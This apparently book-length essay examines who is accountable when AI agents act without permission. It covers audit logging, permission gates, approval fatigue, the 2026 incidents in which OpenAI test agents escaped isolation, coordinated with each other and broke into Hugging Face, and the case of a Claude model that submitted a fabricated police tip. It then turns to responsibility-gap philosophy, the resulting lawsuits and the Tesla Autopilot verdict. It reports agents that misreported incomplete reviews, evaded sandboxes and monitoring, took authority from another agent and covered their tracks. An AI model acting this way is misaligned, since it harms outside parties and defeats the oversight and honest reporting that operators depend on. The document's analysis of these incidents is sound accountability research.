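An agent should not write or certify its own evidence, because it may leave things out and nobody could tell from its report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, more than half of the total, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt had a similar weakness.

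In *AgentCap*, the policy component creates an audit entry in the same step as its decision and puts the entry's number in the token before signing it. It also creates an entry for each refusal. The agent cannot skip or edit these entries. Brömme would also put the staff and keys that protect the evidence under a different manager from the one who runs the agents or, in a small organisation, at least in a separate system.

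Someone still has to notice missing entries. Brömme proposes a coverage rate, *C* = *M*/*N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have produced an entry and *M* is the number that did. If the bank statement lists 40 refunds on Tuesday and the log has 38 of them, *C* is 0.95 and the shop has two payments to explain. *N* has to come from outside the log, because otherwise the shop would divide 38 by 38 and find nothing wrong.

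### Should a person have to agree first?

*LERA* requires more than a rule-based gate for irreversible actions. The system cannot act until a judgment permits it, instead of being allowed to act unless someone stops it, as is usual. Its two axioms are that permission, not ability, determines whether a system may act, and that an action must be a consequence of a judgment, not merely come after it.

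There is a good case for this, because an emergency stop works only once the action has begun, and staff under pressure can skip an ordinary approval or fill it in afterwards, as the planners at Minab skipped the civilian-harm review. *LERA* deliberately accepts the resulting delay in fields where mistakes are irreversible, but reports no measurements of that delay or of the harm it would prevent.

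However, delay can also be unsafe. Knight's losses kept growing for as long as the faulty router stayed connected. If the rule had also required a completed judgment before disconnecting it, the losses would have continued until that judgment was made. Designers would have to exempt actions that stop other actions, and decide which actions qualify.

The larger difficulty is that *LERA* guarantees that someone makes a judgment, but it does not guarantee the judgment's quality or prescribe who makes it. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading satisfies the architecture, and there is evidence that people do this. Users approve 97% of permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Many of the requests are surely harmless, so the percentage alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic's *How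 we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same habit and calls it *approval fatigue*.

The website Hyrax reports stronger evidence from Anthropic's tests. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the data to justify letting the classifier replace routine approvals. Users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, so people seem to exercise judgment when the question is large enough.

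Other research suggests that the number and wording of permission requests matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust, and suggests that each request should show whether the action can be undone.

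Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe, and gave each person one of four displays. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. The fourth display organised the same facts around what the action would bring about, and people who saw it approved 24.2%.

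The last improvement could be due to chance, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, but the gain from giving people the evidence at all is large. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Unsafe requests will be much rarer at work than in this study, so the vigilance decrement may undo some of the gain.

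At 33 seconds each, a shop's 600 daily claims take five and a half hours to approve. If the policy component settles the ordinary claims and passes on only the 30 that break a pattern, the work takes about 17 minutes, and the reviewer is more likely to think about each one. This keeps *LERA*'s best idea, that nothing happens without permission, and reserves human review for decisions where it adds something. For a strike on a building or the deletion of a hospital's records, there are fewer actions and the harm is far greater, so a fresh human judgment on each one is worth the delay.

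### A valid permission and a false premise

Separating proposal, permission and execution would not stop the customer who copied her photograph from a stranger's claim. The agent fills in the form correctly, and the price, date and card match the order record, so the policy component issues a token, the gateway accepts it and the bank pays. The audit record is complete, signed and compliant, but the shop has paid a fraudulent claim.

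None of the separated parts made a mistake, because none was responsible for checking whether the grinder was broken. The rule about trusted sources doesn't help, since it tests where a detail came from and not whether it is correct. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot compensate for a source that the operator wrongly trusts. The out-of-date delivery date that led the agent to refuse a valid claim was in the shop's own order record, just as the school at Minab was in the military's own database. Separation would not have stopped Robodebt either, because a gate that enforced the department's rules would have issued a valid token for every unlawful debt.

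Models are poor at catching this sort of error themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the tools agents used. The agents flagged an obvious error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

One part of the problem is easier to solve, the case where each step is allowed but the result is not. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the check covers how the agent made the file.

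Their monitor tracks which files came from which. In 120 runs with an attack, it cut unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 with one small open-weight model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate check, the monitor detected 95% of the violations visible in a single request and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When part of the record was missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

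A monitor can do this because everything it has to check happened inside the system. But to find out the condition of a coffee grinder in a customer's kitchen, the shop needs outside validation, such as the courier's report or the returned grinder. If Marsh decides to do without that validation for small refunds, she accepts the risk of paying a few false claims, and the audit record lists the delegation under her name.

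## AI agents that acted without permission in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had used other organisations' computers in ways nobody had approved. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic reported in October that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, also in July. Each company was both the provider and the deployer of its agents, so neither could blame a customer.

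### Seven weeks of missed signs at OpenAI

OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software by running them on isolated virtual computers. It left off the safeguards its public products have because they would have stopped the models from showing their full ability. Some agents, stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, got around the isolation, exchanged messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the order in which people discovered what the agents had done.

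| Date | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message channel |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed under heavy use by agents | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed the tests |
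| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It stopped the intrusion and announced it publicly |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public |

The agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The security team had repaired the fault it could see, but the people who knew most about the cause worked elsewhere in the company. Similarly, the staff who needed the analyst's note about the school at Minab could not access it.

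Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) accurately reported in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the activity, but by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already detected the agents and begun to contain them.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. In August it estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash on revised software had the same weakness.

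One agent wrote in its reasoning that its assignment did not cover Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no one at OpenAI had given either agent the right to approve anything. Some other agents refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable.

OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred", that it ran its internal tests without safeguards it already had, and that it should have responded faster to early signs. It named no individual, and in its August account it did not mention compensation for Hugging Face.

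At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in but not the sighting in May, the first repair or the discovery on 19 July, so the reviewers could examine the agents' conduct much more fully than the staff's.

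Since then, OpenAI has required monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. Severe alerts now page a person, who must pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. That limit would have been too slow for Knight Capital, which lost its money in about 45 minutes, but the intrusion into Hugging Face took days. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It withdrew the model mainly responsible and began training its models to stop when a task is impossible.

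### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11.27 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A false tip to detectives might well count as destructive, but the model had to judge that for itself. The person who wrote the instructions had left that gap, and the test software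 allowed the model to act on a live site.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police had been unaware of the tip because their website had marked it as spam and no investigator had received it. Unlike Hugging Face, which had a strong reason to look for its intruder, the police had no reason to investigate.

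The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, while OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about two days of its own alert, though OpenAI had a live attack to stop.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In other cases, Claude models exploited a simple software flaw, got round restrictions on data and sent sensitive forms. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name most of the organisations, partly at their request.

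Better instructions would not have been enough. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another test, in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. The model still sent several forms because it misread the page and expected another confirmation page to follow. A barrier outside the model, like the permission gates described earlier, would have worked in both cases.

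Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had little impact because it was stopped by a spam filter that Anthropic did not run and had not known about. If the filter had let it through, a detective might have spent days on it or called the victim's family. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it might revise that view. The police replied that the message still presented invented information as though it came from someone who knew something about a killing.

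Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the tip and added a further check for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. On the day the report appeared, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The White House described the cases as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

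OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described these incidents as partly a failure of operational security. The company had strengthened its defences that spring but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

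A letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about those incidents, including whether it could confirm there were only three. The October report later showed that Anthropic could not rule out other, milder incidents.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Nobody at either company ordered these acts, and nobody was watching when they happened. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would produce cases in which no human could fairly be blamed. His argument can be set out in four steps:

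1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known what it would do.
2. Machines that learn can act in ways that their makers and operators can neither predict nor prevent.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he did not expect, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered them.

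In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. The commander who sends it out does not control which target it picks. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

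The argument depends mostly on its second step, and whether that step holds depends on how narrowly one describes the act. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted how its agents would get into Hugging Face, because they used flaws that were unknown at the time. But staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and the company was testing its models' ability to break into systems, so it could have foreseen that an agent might attack something outside the test. Similarly, nobody would have guessed that Claude would write to homicide detectives, but a program that performs tasks on random live web pages will sooner or later send a form to someone.

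The companies also still had some control. OpenAI could have run its monitors on the tests, and Anthropic could have used copies of websites instead of the originals. But their staff had no control at the moment the agents acted, just as Vasquez had none in Tempe once Herzberg was a second away. In both episodes, the decisions that mattered came weeks or months earlier.

### Three replies

One common reply is that whoever delegates a task to a machine they cannot fully predict has chosen to take the risk and is responsible for the result. This works well for OpenAI, which removed safeguards on purpose and had a better monitor available, and for Anthropic, which let a model act on strangers' websites without forbidding it to submit forms. But a hospital might test a machine for years, supervise it closely and still see it harm a patient in a way that nobody could have expected. Delegation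 alone would not make anyone there blameworthy. The reply holds when people delegate carelessly, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done.

It does not identify a person either. Neither company has said who approved the test conditions. At OpenAI, the team that saw the agents in May may not have been able to stop the tests, and the leaders who could have stopped them did not know. This is another case of Thompson's problem of many hands. An inquiry with access to the staff could probably establish who was responsible, as the Royal Commission did for much of Robodebt.

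Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take another approach in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that the gap is really several problems, and the episodes bear them out to different degrees:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. It looks small in both cases.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain what the system did. Anthropic was still unsure in August how far its models had known that they were on the real internet.
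- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from those in power. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had public bodies mainly in mind, but the limits on METR and Redwood's review had a similar effect.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when people do not know that preventing a harm is their job, or cannot do it. The sighting in May is a clear example.

Splitting the gap into four is useful because each part needs a different remedy. For example, OpenAI's new rules on who must escalate an alert address active responsibility but do little for a member of the public who wants an explanation. However, splitting the gap can also make the original worry seem resolved. If a machine does serious harm despite every reasonable precaution, the culpability gap will remain however well a company closes the other three.

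A third reply is to accept that remaining gap and ask someone to take on the consequences anyway. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), in response to Sparrow, that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The agreement has to come before the harm, since an offer made afterward is easy to limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such a promise about its tests. OpenAI accepted fault in general terms after the event, but it contests the lawsuits that followed.

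Accepting liability would have cost Anthropic almost nothing in Philadelphia, where the measurable loss was a little police time. The case shows the limit of liability, because the police objected mainly to the fabricated evidence and to hearing about it so late, and money would not fix either problem. A rich company might also treat liability as a fee for taking risks. Still, payment helps a victim who needs compensation more than a finding of blame does.

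If a criminal breaks into the server that runs the shop's refund agent and rewrites its instructions so that it repeatedly sends him £200, he is responsible because he knew what he was doing. There is no responsibility gap, even though the first step of Matthias's argument seems to excuse the shop, which had lost control and had no idea what the agent would do. The shop may also be at fault if it had ignored a security update for months. At Hugging Face, the agents did what a criminal would have done, but no person intended it, and that causes trouble for laws written with criminals in mind.

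### How the law reaches the company

The law of agency governs people who act for others. A company is bound by what its agents do within the authority it has given them, or appears to have given them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because only a person can be a legal agent. In practice this makes it harder for the company to avoid responsibility, since it cannot argue that an instrument was acting for its own purposes.

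In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused his claim. In the small Canadian case that followed, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

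In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's defence, which it took to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

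The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on what the company told him. Hugging Face had no such dealings with the agents that broke in, so any claim it brought would need a different legal basis.

Negligence is the most natural basis for liability. The harm must be of a kind the company should have foreseen, but the exact course of events need not have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Britain's highest court held the employer liable because a burn was the sort of injury to expect from a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would gain little from proving that its agents used unknown flaws if it should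 have foreseen that they might break into someone's computer.

A negligence claim needs a victim who has suffered damage and has a reason to go to court. OpenAI's own report contains much of the evidence that a claimant would want, including the sighting in May and the monitors that OpenAI did not use. But Hugging Face has not sued and has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and the police in Philadelphia would struggle to show a loss.

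Laws against hacking do not define the offence by such a loss, but most require a guilty state of mind. The main US federal statute covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and in Britain the offender must know that the access is unauthorised. As far as the published accounts show, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face until 20 July. Some agents had written that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, but it is doubtful that a court would treat a model's text as the company's knowledge, since a company's knowledge is usually that of its staff.

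The false tip raises the same problem. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to offer police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. Claude's message closely fits that description, but no person at Anthropic had the knowledge that the offence requires.

### Two lawsuits over Hugging Face

On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them, which would break California's computer crime law. In case OpenAI blames its agents, the group cites a section of the state's Civil Code, in force since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face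 Breach* (2026) quotes both provisions.

The Civil Code section removes one defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST could argue that OpenAI knew from late May that its agents were getting out and continued the tests. A court would then have to decide whether knowing about that danger is the same as knowing about the intrusion.

LASST also has to show why it can bring the suit. California's computer crime law lets the owner of an affected computer claim damages, but Hugging Face is not involved in the suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and says it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim has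 some chance. LASST wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a stronger case on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). This largely avoids the problem of intent. OpenAI has admitted that it ran the tests with reduced safeguards, so Bonta does not need to prove that anyone there knew about the intrusion while it was happening. His case can also proceed without a claim from Hugging Face.

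*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" and counts about 80 incidents involving OpenAI's agents. If a court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, it will have rejected the second step of Matthias's argument for this case. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, and Anthropic's reports support it. But it is a poor answer on foreseeability, because a careful company should expect a problem common to the whole industry. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling as of early December 2026.

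### What customers sign

When a customer runs the agent, the contract usually decides whether the customer or the provider bears the loss. The software researcher Christoph Treude read the policies of nine AI coding tools and found that providers consistently give users the rights to whatever the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful, and for what happens afterwards. This is reasonable for a tool that suggests a line of code while a programmer watches, but harder to defend for an agent that writes a whole program overnight.

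*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares providers' contracts with the products themselves, using 121 documents that cover four coding agents, the controls of the platforms where the agents work, and the terms of seven providers. A coding agent can propose changes to a project under its own name, so the record lists the agent as the author while the contract holds the human responsible. That is defensible if a person checks the work before it goes live. Two of the four agents require a person to act at that point, one only advises it, and the fourth can approve changes itself if it rates the risk below a threshold the customer has set.

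The terms of the tool Cursor make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that does this evaluation and records the result as an approval. A customer who relies on that product can therefore be answerable for a check done by the provider's software. Farrag and Saber also found no record in any of the documentation that would prove a user had done the required check. A manager could approve 50 changes without reading any of them, and the log would look the same as if she had studied them all.

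The study covers what companies publish, not what programmers do, and some firms surely keep better records than their documentation describes. It still finds a mismatch like the one between Palantir's contract and what some Centcom staff expected of its software.

These contracts bind only the provider and the customer, so they can't take away the rights of an outsider whose systems the agent damages. If a customer's coding agent had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have sued the customer, the provider or both, regardless of their contract. The contract would determine only which of them ended up paying, and a small customer might not have the money.

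### Owners, dogs and wolves

Lawmakers can settle such questions in advance. California, for example, has banned the "autonomous AI" defence, but only for claims under that state's law. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a federal AI Agent Accountability Act, which appears not to have become law as of early December. The European Union has instead used product liability.

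Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain looked to medieval English rules about animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains how they sort AI systems by risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
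| High risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents on their own |

If AI agents are classed like animals, owners are responsible for the Pomeranians and pit bulls, and the pit bulls need closer regulation. People mostly tolerate the foxes, and regulation should keep the wolves away from anything dangerous. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests a legal status like a corporation's, with insurance pools or public funds to pay their victims.

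The magazine seems wrong to present the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, in a test that OpenAI had designed, and OpenAI could shut them down once it noticed. In the researchers' terms, they were pit bulls whose owner had left the gate open. Treating such agents as wolves would move the cost from OpenAI to an insurance pool or the taxpayer. Giving them a corporation's status would be worse, since a company could then place its riskiest agents in a legal shell with no money.

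Weinstock's other, more useful proposal is that every agent have a digital "dog tag" listing its owner, its permissions and the authority it acts under. If the form in Philadelphia had carried Anthropic's name, the police could have called the company in July. A tag might have helped less at Hugging Face, because the agents there tried to cover their tracks, and a program that can steal credentials can probably remove its tag. Hugging Face would have been safer if its systems had rejected any agent without a tag.

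## Dividing fault in court: the Tesla Autopilot verdict

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Tesla itself. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla will owe about $243 million if the verdict survives an appeal. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

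### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph while the car steered itself. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

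In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert but no explanation. Uber's car in Tempe had failed at cognition because it did not classify Herzberg consistently. The Tesla seems to have recognised most of what lay ahead, so the argument was about what its software should have done next.

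McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

### What each side blamed

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly in three ways and had oversold it.

The first complaint was that Autopilot worked on roads where it wasn't meant to be used. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is a two-lane country road, mostly unlit, where people walk and park, but McGee could still switch Autopilot on there. Tesla had a rule about suitable roads but left it to the driver to enforce, much as Knight Capital had an exposure limit that it never connected to its router.

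The second was about how the car monitored its driver. Autopilot warned drivers who did not keep their hands on the wheel. If they ignored enough warnings, it gave them a "strikeout" and switched off. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

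The plaintiffs also said the car should have braked for hazards outside its lane, such as the Tahoe.

Their evidence on marketing included a partly staged commercial that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year human intervention would make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he said Musk had not influenced his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched online videos, including one that showed people driving a Tesla without using their hands. He also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, though he knew that it was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job.

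Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator after ignoring repeated warnings, and Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have overridden him and stopped. The claim about 2019 cars matters because Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product.

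Tesla's argument is strong against the complaint about braking but weaker against the other two, because General Motors had since 2017 sold a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. In its motion, Tesla argues only that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable car with all of the features they wanted.

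Causation was the harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. A driver whose car isn't steering itself has more reason to look up, but nobody could prove that McGee would have. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have suspended him from Autopilot that day.

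In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation and sent the claims about design and warnings to a jury. She reasoned that McGee's bad driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also noted that drivers might find it hard to learn about Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

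### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury first set the compensation for the harm, then decided who had caused it and in what proportion. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, puts the combined compensation for Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million.

| | Benavides Leon's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
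| McGee's share (67%) | $39.53 million | $46.9 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.47 million | $23.1 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Tesla owes | | | $242.57 million |

Under *comparative fault*, each party is responsible for the loss in proportion to its share of the blame. McGee was not on trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share. Tesla does not have to pay that share, so the plaintiffs get only McGee's settlement for that part of the loss, even if it was far below $86 million.

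The same percentages could have led to very different payments under other rules. Under *joint and several liability*, the plaintiffs could have demanded the full $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue McGee for his part. Some states apply that rule only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, so Tesla would still have owed only its own share there. If the jury had assigned Angulo 10% of the fault for where he parked, comparative fault would have reduced his damages by $7 million. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, which a few states keep, he would have received nothing.

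Compensation is meant to cover a loss, so the court can divide it among those who caused it. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant for its own conduct and to deter others, so the jury did not reduce the $200 million to Tesla's 33% share of the fault. To win punitive damages in Florida, a plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard than compensation requires. The state's supreme court has also required a manufacturer's disregard for life to be equivalent to manslaughter.

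A jury can find, without contradicting itself, that a company bears the smaller share of the fault and also deserves punishment. McGee was careless for a few seconds, although he had ignored warnings for months. Tesla had years to consider whether to let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, accident investigators at the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply. It says in its defence that the federal road-safety regulator rejected the recommendation.

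### The missing crash data

The jury also heard a dispute about the car's record of the crash. Within moments of the impact, the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's system confirmed receipt. The car then marked its local copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that an engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database too. Tesla later said in court that it had the data on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with that testimony.

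About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician gave him a thumb drive and said the data on it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day.

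For years the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the snapshot, and the company said it did not have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer. The hacker objected that this could start a software update and destroy the evidence, and the two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a copy. That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

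Both sides then claimed that the recovered snapshot helped them. The plaintiffs used it to make a video of the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe without warning McGee. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said it showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching.

The distances support arguments on both sides. The car first detected the Tahoe from about 170 feet away and covered that distance in less than two seconds, so an alert at that point would have given a driver groping on the floor very little time to react. But according to the owner's manual, the collision warning could monitor up to 525 feet ahead, a distance the car would have covered in nearly six seconds at that speed.

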